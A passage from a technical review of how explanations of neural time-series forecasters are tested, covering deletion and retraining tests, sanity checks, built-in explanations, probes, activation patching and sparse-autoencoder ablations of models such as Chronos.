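|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity | SHAP | 0.114 | 14.1% |
| | Replace with overall mean | 0.086 | 13.0% |
| | Replace with window mean | 0.069 | 13.2% |
| | Random | 0.000 | 52.3% |
| Drugstore sales | SHAP | 0.095 | 11.7% |
| | Replace with overall mean | 0.085 | 9.3% |
| | Replace with window mean | 0.070 | 16.0% |
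| | Random | 0.000 | 36.2% |

SHAP is best by one measure and replacement with the overall mean is best by the other. The results can differ because the first measure covers only ten cells, while the second can require removing hundreds. Ozyegen and colleagues advise choosing the measure that suits the purpose.

They also recommend the overall mean rather than the window mean, because it did better in every comparison. But the test's random values average roughly the overall mean, so a nearly linear forecaster would produce this result regardless of which explanation was more useful. Their first measure also averages signed changes over the horizon, so opposite effects on different days can cancel out.

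Later studies cover more kinds of forecaster. *WinTSR* (2024) builds on the two-step rescaling of Ismail and colleagues and tests it on recent architectures, including a foundation model based on a language model. *NVExplain* reports that adding a surrogate made its explanations less faithful on exchange-rate, influenza and weather data. Zhao and colleagues note that researchers still commonly assess attributions with deletion scores, but these scores can depend on the replacement values. TempShap lost its advantage over one-at-a-time removal when the test filled deleted cells with predicted values instead of the training mean.

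Using several replacement values is a partial remedy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) uses four, based on random noise and on local and global averages. An earlier version of the test instead added noise to the training data, so that the network would already have been trained on altered inputs. The researchers dropped that step because it made some classifiers less accurate.

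Averages over a dataset can also mislead. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) tested five attribution methods on four datasets and found that replacements often changed predictions much more for one class than for another. The replacement strategies with the best average results often had the largest differences between classes. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer et al., 2025) used planted signals to investigate whether such differences come from the explanations or from the tests. Forecasting models have no classes, but a similar problem arises on days when every reading is close to the mean. Replacing readings with the mean then barely changes the forecast, however well the attribution ranks them.

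### Removing inputs and training again

A deletion test also mixes the effect of losing information with the effect of giving the network unfamiliar inputs. Hooker and colleagues measured this in image classification by replacing a random 90 percent of each photograph with a constant colour. Their network's accuracy fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent, but a new network trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53 percent. Most of the original drop therefore came from the images' unfamiliar appearance.

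Remove and retrain (ROAR) ranks the inputs of every training and test example by their attributed importance, replaces the top-ranked share, and trains new networks from scratch on the modified data. In the original experiments, five networks were trained for each ranking and level of removal. A ranking is judged better if accuracy falls faster as more inputs are replaced.

ROAR was first checked on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which only four were informative. The worst possible ranking, which removes the 12 uninformative inputs first, looked good without retraining because accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until all 12 were gone. In ROAR tests on three large image datasets, rankings from gradients, integrated gradients and a related method, guided backpropagation, were no better than random ones. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates did much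 better.

The main drawback of ROAR is that it tests a retrained network rather than the one whose predictions were explained. If the grid operator's forecaster uses only the later of two almost identical demand readings, a correct attribution assigns all the importance to that reading. A network retrained without it can use the other reading and forecast almost as well, so ROAR would give the correct attribution a poor score.

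Hooker and colleagues discuss this limitation. They test many levels of removal because accuracy should fall once all the redundant inputs are gone, which in a strongly autocorrelated series may require removing most of the window. A large rise in error after retraining is good evidence that the removed cells held useful information. A small rise doesn't show that they were uninformative, because neighbouring cells may have held the same information.

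*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR also has a persistent bias towards blurry attribution maps. If the same bias exists for time series, ROAR would favour methods that spread credit over neighbouring hours, even when the forecaster uses only one of those hours.

### Randomising the network's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether an attribution changes when the network loses what it has learned. They replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another from the output backwards, and recalculated the attributions. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which forced them to memorise the training examples because there was no real relationship to learn. To run this second test on a forecaster, one would train it on shuffled outcomes.

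Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while it calculates gradients, produced almost the same maps when the weights were random, so its maps could not have helped anyone find a fault in the network. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

As the network was randomised, the ranking of integrated gradients' signed scores became unrelated to the original almost at once, but the ranking by absolute size stayed similar, and the outline of the bird in one photograph remained visible. The linear score $w(x - r)$ helps explain this, because randomising the network changes $w$ but not $x - r$, so a cell far from its replacement value still tends to get a large score. A heatmap that highlights a heatwave could therefore look convincing even if it came from an untrained forecaster.

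Passing the weight-randomisation test shows only that the attribution depends on the weights. Occlusion passes easily because it runs the network, and random weights give different forecasts, but its scores can still mislead for the same reasons as other perturbation methods. Whether a method fails also depends partly on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation, which had previously failed, passed.

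### A deletion test on grocery sales

Kechyn applied deletion and insertion tests to the convolutional forecaster of grocery sales. The study's main explanation method starts with every input at a baseline value. It then reveals the real inputs in named groups, such as the seasonal pattern, the recent trend and promotions, and credits each group with the change in the forecast when it appears:

$$c_k = F(m_k) - F(m_{k-1})$$

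Here $m_k$ is the input with the first $k$ groups revealed. The baseline forecast plus all the contributions always equals the real forecast.

Kechyn drew 30 of the 174,685 series at random, then masked or revealed input positions in order of importance. In the deletion test, the forecast changed faster than it did with random ordering, with an average gap of 0.217 between the two curves. In the insertion test, the forecast returned to the original faster than with random ordering, with an average gap of 0.271. Both gaps are statistically significant, and they changed little when Kechyn repeated the tests with four other random seeds.

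The results varied widely between series, with a standard deviation of 0.24 for deletion and 0.44 for insertion. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, the attribution would do worse than random order for about 18 percent of series in the deletion test and 27 percent in the insertion test. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) recommends examining the whole distribution of results for this reason. Kechyn also cautions that the average does not show that the method explains every series equally well.

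The tests appear to have ranked positions by SHAP scores, because the study's main method scores only whole groups and can't rank individual positions. Kechyn also describes the random seeds as controlling the SHAP background, which the group method does not use. Kechyn never states directly which scores produced the ranking, and presents the result as support for the group method. If SHAP produced the ranking, the result instead supports SHAP, which Kechyn rejected for scoring groups because it sometimes gave promotions almost no credit.

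Each group contribution still correctly measures one change to the input. It is doubtful that it predicts other changes, such as the effect of removing only promotions from the full window, because the contributions depend on the order in which the groups are revealed. With the two thermometers that usually agree, the first one revealed would get 250 megawatts of credit and the second only 50. Kechyn acknowledges this dependence and uses one fixed order. The contributions add up to the forecast in any order, so their sum doesn't help to choose between orders.

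Random order is also an easy standard to beat. If a forecaster relies mainly on recent sales, removing the latest days first would do better than random without any explanation method. For images, Hooker and colleagues included an edge filter that doesn't use the network as a control. A similar control for sales would test whether the attributions add anything to the rule that recent days matter most.

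Kechyn then used SHAP scores to study promotions in 40 series that were on promotion between 15 and 85 percent of the time. For each series, Kechyn divided the average size of the scores on promotion days by the average on other days. The median ratio was 1.02, and about 20 percent of the series had a ratio above 2. Kechyn concludes that promotions contribute little to the forecast for most series.

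The ratio is weak evidence for that conclusion. Suppose it uses the scores of the promotion flag itself, the forecast depends linearly on the flag with weight $w$, and a share $p$ of days in the background data have promotions. The flag's score is $w(1-p)$ on promotion days and $-wp$ on other days, so the ratio of their sizes is

$$\frac{|w|(1-p)}{|w|\,p} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

The forecaster's weight on the promotion flag cancels out of the ratio, so if half the background days have promotions, the ratio is 1 no matter how strongly the forecaster relies on the flag. Comparing forecasting errors is more informative. Adding the flag reduced the error from 0.6137 to 0.6102, about 0.6 percent, which suggests that past promotions add little useful information on average.

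### Building the explanation into the forecaster

Zheng and colleagues take a different approach with IB-Forecast, a forecaster that selects a small part of the input window before it makes its forecast. It first standardises each variable using the window's own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then subtracts a learned repeating pattern $Q$, such as an average day. It divides the remaining deviations into blocks of 12 time steps, and a small transformer opens or closes a gate for each block:

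$$D = \frac{X - \mu}{\sigma} - Q_{\text{past}}, \qquad \hat{Y} = \sigma \odot \big(g(m \odot D) + Q_{\text{future}}\big) + \mu$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for every cell in an open block and 0 for every other cell, and $g$ is the part of the network that predicts future deviations. Training penalises the forecaster for opening more gates than the user's budget allows. The explanation consists of the open blocks, the mean, the standard deviation and the repeating pattern.

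To test this explanation, Zheng and colleagues use a deletion score called comprehensiveness and a second score called sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the change in the forecast after they delete the selected inputs, divided by the change after they delete everything. Sufficiency is the corresponding fraction when they keep only the selected inputs, so lower is better. The final score is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. Every method has to select the same number of inputs, between 14 and 20 percent of the window on average, depending on the dataset. The three datasets cover electrical transformers, sampled hourly or every 15 minutes, and the weather:

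| Explanation | Forecaster explained | Transformers, hourly | Transformers, 15-minute | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in mask | IB-Forecast | 0.950 | 0.923 | 0.848 |
| Occlusion | IB-Forecast | 0.820 | 0.637 | 0.703 |
| Dynamask | IB-Forecast | 0.310 | 0.216 | 0.389 |
| Random | IB-Forecast | −0.682 | −0.547 | −0.591 |
| Linear weights | DLinear | 0.387 | 0.521 | 0.838 |
| Patch contributions | PatchDecomp | −0.211 | −0.165 | 0.408 |
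| Attention and variable weights | Temporal Fusion Transformer | −1.478 | −0.347 | 0.420 |

The high scores for IB-Forecast follow largely from its design. The test replaces a deleted block with the repeating pattern at the window's usual level, which is how the forecaster treats a closed block. If the gates stayed the same after the deletion, comprehensiveness would be 1 and sufficiency 0. Zheng and colleagues present this shared treatment as an advantage because it keeps the altered inputs realistic. The test does confirm that the gates work as intended, but the shared treatment makes the comparison with other methods less neutral.

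The test also holds $\mu$ and $\sigma$ fixed, although a real change to a closed block would alter them. In a 96-hour window, raising 12 hours of demand by 80 megawatts raises the mean by 10 megawatts, and the forecaster adds the mean back to every horizon step. The change could also open or close other gates. Readings in closed blocks may therefore still affect the forecast.

An accurate explanation can still score low. DLinear is a linear forecaster, so its weights show exactly how each input affects the forecast, yet it scores only 0.387 on the hourly data. Zheng and colleagues explain that its forecasts depend on inputs spread across the whole window. No small selection of inputs can reproduce such a forecast, so the score measures how concentrated the influence is as well as whether the explanation is faithful.

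*PatchDecomp* (Tomioka and Yoshimura, 2026) divides the inputs into patches, such as one day of one variable, and computes the forecast as an exact sum of their contributions. It combines the patches using attention weights that depend on all of them. Suppose two patches carry values of 10 and 20 and each has a weight of 0.5. The forecast is 15, with contributions of 5 and 10. If changing the first patch reduces its weight to nearly zero and the second patch takes up the rest, the forecast rises to about 20, whereas subtracting the first contribution would predict a fall to 10. The contributions correctly describe how the network calculated the original forecast, but they don't reliably predict what happens when a patch changes.

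Tomioka and Yoshimura tested PatchDecomp on data from five electricity markets by replacing between 5 and 15 percent of the inputs with average values. In every market, removing the patches with the largest contributions changed the forecast more than removing random patches. The changes were also larger than in the same test on the Temporal Fusion Transformer, but one network may simply be more sensitive to missing inputs than the other. They did not test whether the top patches were enough to reproduce the forecast, and PatchDecomp did badly on that test in the comparison by Zheng and colleagues. The two studies also used different data and replacement values, and Zheng and colleagues wrote their own version of PatchDecomp. The results are therefore compatible, because the contributions can identify influential patches in some settings without identifying a small set that is enough to reproduce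 the forecast.

IB-Forecast can be checked on the planted-pulse data without replacement values. Its mask located the original pulse slightly better than PatchDecomp did (a score of 0.912 against 0.900), and the gap was wider when the window also contained the noisy copy (0.878 against 0.815). But PatchDecomp was more precise on the pulse alone (average precision of 0.755 against 0.471), because IB-Forecast tends to select extra cells around the pulse.

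The result with the copy also depends on a training setting that controls how strongly the network limits the information it uses. Zheng and colleagues set it to 0.1 for this test. At 0.02, the value they used for the transformer and weather data, the score fell to between 0.09 and 0.36 because the mask selected the copy instead. Such a mask could still be faithful to the forecaster, but it would be a poor guide to which signal drives future values.

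Limiting the input reduces accuracy only slightly on most of the real data. IB-Forecast's squared error averaged 0.344 over five datasets, compared with 0.343 for the best forecaster without a built-in explanation. On road traffic from 862 sensors, its error was 9 percent higher than that forecaster's. The method also requires training a new forecaster, so the grocer or grid operator could not use it to explain the one they already have.

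## Looking inside the network

PatchDecomp and IB-Forecast are designed to expose part of their computation. Ordinary LSTM and convolutional forecasters lack this feature, and tests on their inputs can't fully make up for it.

### One forecast, two computations

Exponential smoothing is a classical forecasting method that keeps a running average of past readings and gives less weight to older ones. With a smoothing factor of 0.5, each new average is half the old average plus half the new reading. A recurrent network with one hidden number can do this for a window of three readings:

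$$s_t = 0.5\,s_{t-1} + 0.5\,x_t, \qquad s_0 = 0, \qquad \hat{y} = s_3$$

For the readings 8, 4 and 6, the states are 4, 4 and 5, so the forecast is 5. A convolutional network with one filter and fixed weights gives the same result:

$$\hat{y} = 0.125\,x_1 + 0.25\,x_2 + 0.5\,x_3 = 1 + 1 + 3 = 5$$

Substituting the recurrence into itself gives the convolution's formula, so the two networks give the same forecast for every window of three readings, realistic or not. For example, raising the 8 to 16 raises both forecasts by 1. Occlusion, Shapley values, counterfactual searches and DAG-faithfulness therefore give the same results for both networks. The operator's networks $b$ and $5b - 4a$, by contrast, gave different forecasts for unrealistic windows.

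If we set the recurrent network's second state to zero and let the network continue, the forecast becomes $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 6 = 3$. This removes the whole effect of the first two readings, because that state is the only number that carries it. The convolutional network has no running average. Its intermediate numbers are the products 1, 1 and 3, so removing the effect of the first two readings means setting two numbers to zero, which also gives 3.

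Input tests can still refute a proposed mechanism. If either network took a plain average of the three readings, it would forecast 6 for this window, and one run shows that it doesn't. More varied inputs can rule out more mechanisms. If a reading of 16 came before the other three, the recurrent network would forecast 6, while a filter with three weights would still forecast 5. The recurrent network therefore can't be a three-weight filter, but a filter with a fourth weight of 0.0625 would again match its forecast.

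### Reading a quantity from the hidden state

Researchers have to examine the network's intermediate values to choose between accounts that predict the same responses. This work is called mechanistic interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand, and divides its methods into those that only observe the network and those that intervene in it.

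A probe only observes. Suppose the grid operator wants to know whether an LSTM's hidden state contains an estimate of heating demand. A researcher would take these steps:

1. Run the forecaster on several thousand past windows and save the hidden state $h$ from each run.
2. Find the true heating demand $z$ for each window from a separate record.
3. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one such as $\hat{z} = w \cdot h + b$, on some of the windows.
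4. Check whether $\hat{z}$ follows $z$ on the remaining windows.

A close match shows that the state contains the information in a form that a linear formula can recover, but the forecaster may not use it. Suppose the recurrent smoother has a second hidden number that stores the highest reading so far, and the output layer doesn't use it. A probe would recover the highest reading perfectly for every window. For the readings 8, 4 and 6, the second number is 8, but replacing it with any other value would leave the forecast at 5.

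A probe can also succeed even if the network has done nothing to extract the quantity. The slope of a straight trend is a weighted sum of the readings, so a linear probe can find it in any state that simply preserves the input. Researchers check for this by running the same probe on the raw window. If a probe fails, the network may still store the quantity nonlinearly or somewhere the researcher did not look.

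### Changing the hidden state

A state intervention changes a network's internal activations, keeps the input fixed and measures the effect on the forecast. The simplest version is ablation, which replaces part of the state with zero or an average, as when the smoother's second state was set to zero.

Activation patching instead takes the replacement from another run of the same network. Suppose the clean window is (8, 4, 6) and the corrupted one is (0, 4, 6). The corrupted run has states 0, 2 and 4, so it forecasts 4 instead of 5. We then run the corrupted window again, but overwrite the second state with its clean-run value, 4. The network continues from there and forecasts 5. Restoring this one state undoes the whole effect of corrupting the first reading, so that effect must pass through the second state.

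The replacement value matters inside the network for the same reason it matters at the input. Replacing the second state with zero lowers the forecast from 5 to 3. If that state averages 5 over many windows, replacing it with the average raises the forecast to 5.5. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that patching can put the network into hidden states it would never reach by itself. It also warns that an experimenter may patch several correlated quantities together, that a network may have several circuits for the same behaviour, and that the result may hold only for a narrow set of data.

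Broad interventions can hardly avoid patching correlated quantities together. *time2time* (2025) simulates rare events in transformer forecasters by replacing the average and spread over time of every hidden activation at one layer with those from a different series, before the forecaster finishes its computation. If the forecast changes, we know that these averages and spreads matter as a group, but not which of them matter.

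An ablation is easier to interpret when the parts have known meanings. *ConceptTS* (2026) presents a forecaster that passes information through scores for three groups of named concepts. The researchers replaced each group's scores in turn with their averages and measured the forecaster's error on air-pollution data. The error rose by only 0.037 micrograms per cubic metre when they replaced the scores for concepts describing the past window, and by 1.412 for those describing the forecast as a whole. It rose by 43.193 for those describing separate stretches of the forecast, which left the model with almost no forecasting ability. The network's designers chose these concepts in advance, whereas a researcher studying an ordinary LSTM first has to work out what the hidden numbers represent.

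### Why a successful intervention does not identify the algorithm

An intervention shows that changing part of the state changes the forecast. To argue that the network implements a particular algorithm, researchers also match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network's state and swap those parts between runs. If the network implements the algorithm, each swap should change the network's output exactly as swapping the matching variable would change the algorithm's output. For the smoother, the proposed variable might be the running average after two readings. Inserting its value from the window (0, 0, 6) into the run for (8, 4, 6) should give a forecast of 3, and it does.

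The weak point is the matching step. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the function that matches states to variables can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. The paper also tests this on language models with random weights, using a task that requires choosing which of two people's names completes a sentence. The untrained models had learned nothing about names, but with a flexible enough matching function, every swap gave the output that the proposed algorithm predicted.

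Requiring the matching function to be linear prevents this, but it assumes that the network stores information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks don't always do so. They also found that as training went on, simpler functions were enough for a perfect match. A match is therefore better evidence for an algorithm when the matching function is simple.

### Removing features from Chronos

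The most extensive ablation study of a forecaster examines Chronos-T5-Large, a transformer with 710 million parameters. At each layer, it represents each time step as 1,024 numbers, and any of these numbers may contribute to several unrelated quantities. Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, therefore trained sparse autoencoders to separate them. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a state $x$ as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

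$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}},\, 64\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The dictionary has 8,192 features, and TopK keeps the 64 with the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. To ablate a feature, Mishra set its entry in $z$ to zero, calculated $\hat{x}$, replaced $x$ with it in the network and ran the rest of Chronos to produce the forecast. Mishra measured error with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a predicted distribution with the outcome and is lower for better forecasts.

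All 392 ablations of single features made the forecasts worse. A separate test removed features cumulatively, and in the final encoder layer this slightly improved the forecasts:

| Encoder layer | Features tested singly | Median rise in error | Largest rise | Error during cumulative removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 7.05 to 21.54 |
| Middle | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 2.61 to 25.32 |
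| Final | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 3.62 to 2.73 |
| Final, larger run | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 3.59 to 3.58 |

Mishra suggests that the final layer contains features that help with other kinds of series but slightly harm forecasts for the electrical-transformer data in the test. That may be part of the explanation, but results from the larger run suggest a simpler one. Removing any one of 200 features raised the error by almost exactly the same amount, about 2.37, but removing all 200 together left it unchanged.

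This could happen if most of the rise came from the autoencoder. Each ablation replaces the real state with an imperfect reconstruction, which may worsen the forecast even if the removed feature does nothing. The errors at the start of the cumulative tests fit this explanation, since they differ widely between layers, whereas an unmodified Chronos has a single error on the same windows. Inserting the reconstruction with every feature left in would test this, but Mishra reports no such control. The finding that every feature matters is therefore doubtful, at least for the final layer.

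In the middle layer, removing a single feature raised the error by a median of 1.26 and a maximum of 38.61. A constant error from the reconstruction can't explain that difference, so some features there clearly have large effects. These effects don't simply add up, however. When 64 features from the same ranking were removed, the total error was only 25.32, less than the rise from removing that one feature.

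Mishra also labelled features by comparing their activity with known patterns in artificial series. In the middle layer, 1,024 features responded to upward jumps in level and only 45 to seasonality. Since this layer also had the largest ablation effects, Mishra concludes that Chronos relies more on detecting abrupt changes than on detecting periodic patterns. But the labels are based on correlations, like the results of a probe, and the ablations compare layers, not kinds of feature. Removing the jump features and the seasonal features separately would test the conclusion more directly.

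*TSAE* (2026) trains a more elaborate sparse autoencoder on PatchTST, another transformer forecaster. Its ablations remove components of the autoencoder, so they help explain how it works but not which features PatchTST uses.

### Information that the forecast does not follow

In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) used probes, input changes and state interventions on the same forecasters. They studied nine foundation models: eight transformers and TTM-R2, a network of fully connected layers. They generated series from simple laws such as a straight trend, an oscillation or a gradual return to a long-run mean. For each law, they made pairs of histories that had identical random noise and differed in only one parameter, such as the slope of the trend.

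They first tested how well a linear probe could read the parameter from the hidden states. They then measured whether the forecast changed in the same way as the true future. If $\Delta \hat{y}_\tau$ is the difference between the two forecasts at horizon step $\tau$, $\Delta y_\tau$ is the difference between the true futures, and a bar marks an average over the horizon, the score is

$$u = \frac{\sum_\tau \big(\Delta \hat{y}_\tau - \overline{\Delta \hat{y}}\big)\big(\Delta y_\tau - \overline{\Delta y}\big)}{\sum_\tau \big(\Delta y_\tau - \overline{\Delta y}\big)^2}$$

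If a steeper slope raises the next three true values by 1, 2 and 3 but raises the forecasts by only 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the forecast changes in the wrong direction. Yang and colleagues average this score over many pairs and divide the average by the score of a reference forecaster that is given the law and the other parameters.

The main comparison covers seven laws and nine models, or 63 combinations. In 42 of them, the probe's correlation with the parameter was more than 95 percent of the best the reference could achieve. But the median forecast response over all 63 was only 0.46. Of those 42 combinations, 20 had a response below 0.5, including five that moved in the wrong direction. These are some of the results for the slope of a trend:

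| Model | Probe score for the slope | Forecast response to the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Moirai | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Time-MoE | 1.00 | −0.45 |
| Timer-XL | 1.00 | −0.82 |
| TimesFM 3 | 0.37 | 1.01 |

A probe of Timer-XL would show that its state contains the slope almost perfectly, but this doesn't mean the model extends trends, because a steeper rise in the history makes its forecast bend downwards. A low score isn't always a mistake, because the reference is based on the trend continuing, which is information the model doesn't have. Poor forecasting doesn't fully explain the low scores either, since five of the 49 combinations whose forecasts passed a basic accuracy check still responded in the wrong direction.

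TimesFM 3 has the opposite pattern, in which the probe mostly fails but the forecast responds to the slope almost perfectly. Yang and colleagues traced this to a step before the transformer. When the trend is steep enough, the model fits a straight line, subtracts it from the input, extends it into the future and adds it back to the forecast. The slope therefore bypasses the hidden states that the probe examines. When the researchers switched this step off, the probe score rose above 0.99. Convolutional or recurrent forecasters that subtract a window's average before the first layer could mislead a probe in the same way.

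TimesFM 2.5 has two output layers that share the rest of the network, including the hidden states. The layers score 0.92 and 0.65 for their response to the slope. No probe of the shared states could reveal this difference.

### What "causal" means in a state intervention

Yang and colleagues next looked for changes to the hidden state that would produce the right response. Let $J$ be the table of derivatives of the forecast with respect to the hidden state. They chose the change $v$ that minimises

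$$\| J v - \Delta y \|^2 + \lambda \| v \|^2$$

This is a counterfactual search inside the network. The first term pushes the forecast toward the desired change, and the second keeps the change to the state small. The researchers then applied the change and ran the rest of the network. They found an effective change for each of the 63 combinations, with a median score of 1.00.

The existence of such a change is weak evidence that the network has a mechanism for the parameter. The forecasts have only 16 horizon steps, while the state of Chronos-2 has 768 adjustable numbers at each position, so a search can often find a suitable change for any reasonable target. The successful changes lay mostly in a small shared set of directions, but this is also weak evidence, because when the researchers shuffled the targets among the histories, the changes needed just as few directions in 51 of the 63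 combinations.

When the researchers changed the parameter in the input, the hidden state also changed in a way that had almost nothing in common with the calculated change, with a median cosine similarity of 0.028. They report that 99.6 percent of the input-driven change, measured by squared length, lay in directions with no immediate effect on the forecast. A high figure is expected here, because a random change to 768 numbers that control 16 outputs would average at least 97.9 percent. More usefully, they found that the small remaining part produced a median response of only 0.28.

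For these reasons, Yang and colleagues use "causal" only for the effect of changing the hidden state at a particular layer. Measuring this effect does not identify causes in the process that generated the data, or establish that the model naturally uses the directions they found. The same limits apply to any state intervention designed to produce a chosen forecast.

### Tools that look more internal than they are

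NVExplain uses a forecaster's internal states without intervening in them. Li and colleagues move the input window forward one step at a time, save the model's summary vector $Z$ for each window, and measure how far it moves: $m_\tau = \| Z_{\tau+1} - Z_\tau \|$. The score for the reading $j$ steps back, at horizon step $h$, is a weighted sum of these movements:

$$S(j,h) = \sum_{a=0}^{j-1} m_{t-1-a}\, e^{-a/s_h}$$

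The constant $s_h$ grows with the horizon, so that older movements count for more in distant predictions. The method then normalizes the scores for each horizon step so they add up to 1, without changing their order.

Li and colleagues tested this on MOMENT, a transformer, and describe the results as preliminary. They replaced the top-ranked readings with the dataset mean and counted the horizon steps at which the forecast changed clearly more than in control tests. With their method, this happened at 96.3 percent of steps on weather data and 88.9 percent on exchange rates, compared with 64.8 and 67.6 percent for TimeSHAP.

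The formula makes these results hard to interpret. No term in the sum is negative, so the score can only grow as $j$ increases. If the latest three movements are 3, 1 and 2, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the scores are 3, 3.5 and 4. Different movements would change the scores but not their order. As printed, the formula always ranks the oldest reading highest. The paper's heatmap shows the most weight on recent readings, so the software may count in the other direction. Either way, the ranking does not depend on the network, and the deletion test uses only the ranking. The high deletion-test scores may therefore show only that recent readings matter most, and the comparison does not include a simple "latest first" rule to check this.

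Even with a different formula, a large shift in the internal state would not reliably indicate influence on the forecast. Yang and colleagues found that most of the shift caused by an input change had no immediate effect on the forecast. The deletion test changes only inputs, so it could at best establish behavioural faithfulness.

TimeSAE uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool from mechanistic interpretability, but it is not an internal method because the autoencoder is trained on the input series instead of the network's activations. Oublal and colleagues could therefore apply it to TimeGPT, a commercial model they accessed over the internet. Most of the forecasters they tested were transformers, but they also tested the linear model DLinear. TimeSAE's convolutional layers are part of the autoencoder, not the forecasters it explains.

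The two versions of exponential smoothing illustrate the difference. An autoencoder trained on the recurrent network's states could find the running average. TimeSAE would receive identical forecasts from both networks, so it could not distinguish them.

Oublal and colleagues measure faithfulness by removing the relevant concepts, decoding the result into a new series $\tilde{x}^-$ and calculating $\| F(x) - F(\tilde{x}^-) \|^2$. On one set of electrical-transformer data, TimeSAE scored 2.12 and the next-best method 1.90. As in the Chronos ablations, an imperfect reconstruction could raise the score by itself, because the new forecast is compared with the forecast for the original series rather than the forecast for the reconstruction with all concepts intact. TimeSAE's training includes a penalty for reconstructions that change the forecast, which should limit the problem.

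### What patching one site at a time can miss

A well-controlled intervention on one part of a network may still mispredict what happens when another part changes too. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show why. Suppose part A of a network feeds part B, and write their values as $a$ and $b$. Both are normally 0, and B copies A unless someone overrides it. Consider two accounts of how they affect the output:

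$$y = a + b \qquad \text{and} \qquad y = a + b + a(b - a)$$

If we set A to 1, B copies it and also becomes 1, so both accounts predict an output of 2. If we set only B to 3, A stays at 0 and both predict 3. The extra term is zero whenever we set only one of them, because either $a = 0$ or $b = a$. If we set both A to 1 and B to 3, the first account predicts 4 and the second predicts 6.

Kadu and colleagues propose a direct test. Let $Y(u, v)$ be the output with A set to $u$ and B set to $v$, where 0 stands for the normal value of each. The test calculates

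$$T = Y(u, v) - Y(u, 0) - Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)$$

If B's effect does not depend on A, $T$ is zero. In the example, $T$ is $4 - 1 - 3 + 0 = 0$ for the simpler account and $6 - 0 - 3 + 0 = 3$ for the other. The test needs two measurements that ordinary patching leaves out, one with both parts changed and one with A changed while B stays at its normal value.

The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of parts. A cubic formula for two parts has 10 coefficients. When the connection between the parts is linear apart from a constant, patching one part at a time can determine only 7 independent combinations of these coefficients, leaving 30 percent undetermined. With five parts, it can determine 16 of 56, leaving 71.4 percent undetermined. The exponential smoother's step from one state to the next is linear in this way. Patching one part at a time misses less through other kinds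 of connection. Through a softmax, which transformers use to weight their inputs, it misses no interaction terms in the idealised case.

In trained networks, patching one part at a time usually gives some evidence of how parts interact, but the evidence is weak. Kadu and colleagues analysed 185 runs of three language models. Patching one part at a time could in principle distinguish all the cubic formulas they considered, but in 171 of the runs, the mean-square signal from the interaction they looked for was more than ten times as large when they patched both parts together.

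The missed interaction may be small. The four-measurement test was applied to a known circuit in the language model GPT-2 small that chooses between two people's names. Changing an earlier component altered the effect of a later one by a median of 2.62 percent of its typical size, although the largest change within a run was typically 17.4 percent. A repeat on 24 new sentences also found small changes, but the planned comparison with unrelated components was inconclusive, so the result was reported as exploratory. The study included no forecasters. In Chronos, the combined effect of the features clearly differed from the sum of their separate effects, so forecasters may well contain larger interactions.

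### Applying these methods to recurrent and convolutional forecasters

Yang and colleagues examined nine models, none of them recurrent or convolutional. Hydrologists have probed LSTMs that forecast river flow, but probing can't show whether the forecast depends on the information detected. Researchers can also intervene on the internal states of recurrent and convolutional networks, though the structure of these networks affects how to interpret the results.

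In a convolutional forecaster, the dilations determine which intermediate values can reach the forecast. The operator's network has four layers, with kernel size 3 and dilations of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Its three upper layers use the first layer's output only at even distances from the last position, up to 28 hours back. Changing that output at any of the other 81 of its 96 positions should have no effect on the forecast, so if it does, the experiment contains a mistake.

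In an LSTM, the effect of overwriting a cell state entry depends on when the change is made. Suppose a researcher overwrites one entry 24 hours before the end of the window, and the forget gate for that entry stays at 0.9. If the gates don't change in response, only about 8 percent of the change remains in the final state. The forecast may hardly move, so the researcher could wrongly conclude that the model does not use the entry. Making the same change in the last hour would test whether the output layer uses it. A change that persists can also alter the gates at every later step, so a large effect on the forecast need not come from the overwritten entry alone.

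## River-flow LSTMs examined from outside and inside

Some hydrologists have studied river-flow LSTMs by reading the networks' memory cells and fitting probes to them. Others have changed the weather inputs and checked whether the predicted flow responds as a real river would. The memory-cell studies gave more reassuring results.

### Why a river model needs a memory

A river's catchment is the area of land that drains into it. The networks receive daily weather averaged over a catchment, usually for the past 365 days, and predict the river's flow on the last of those days. Many also receive fixed facts about the catchment, such as its soil type and altitude, but none receive past flow.

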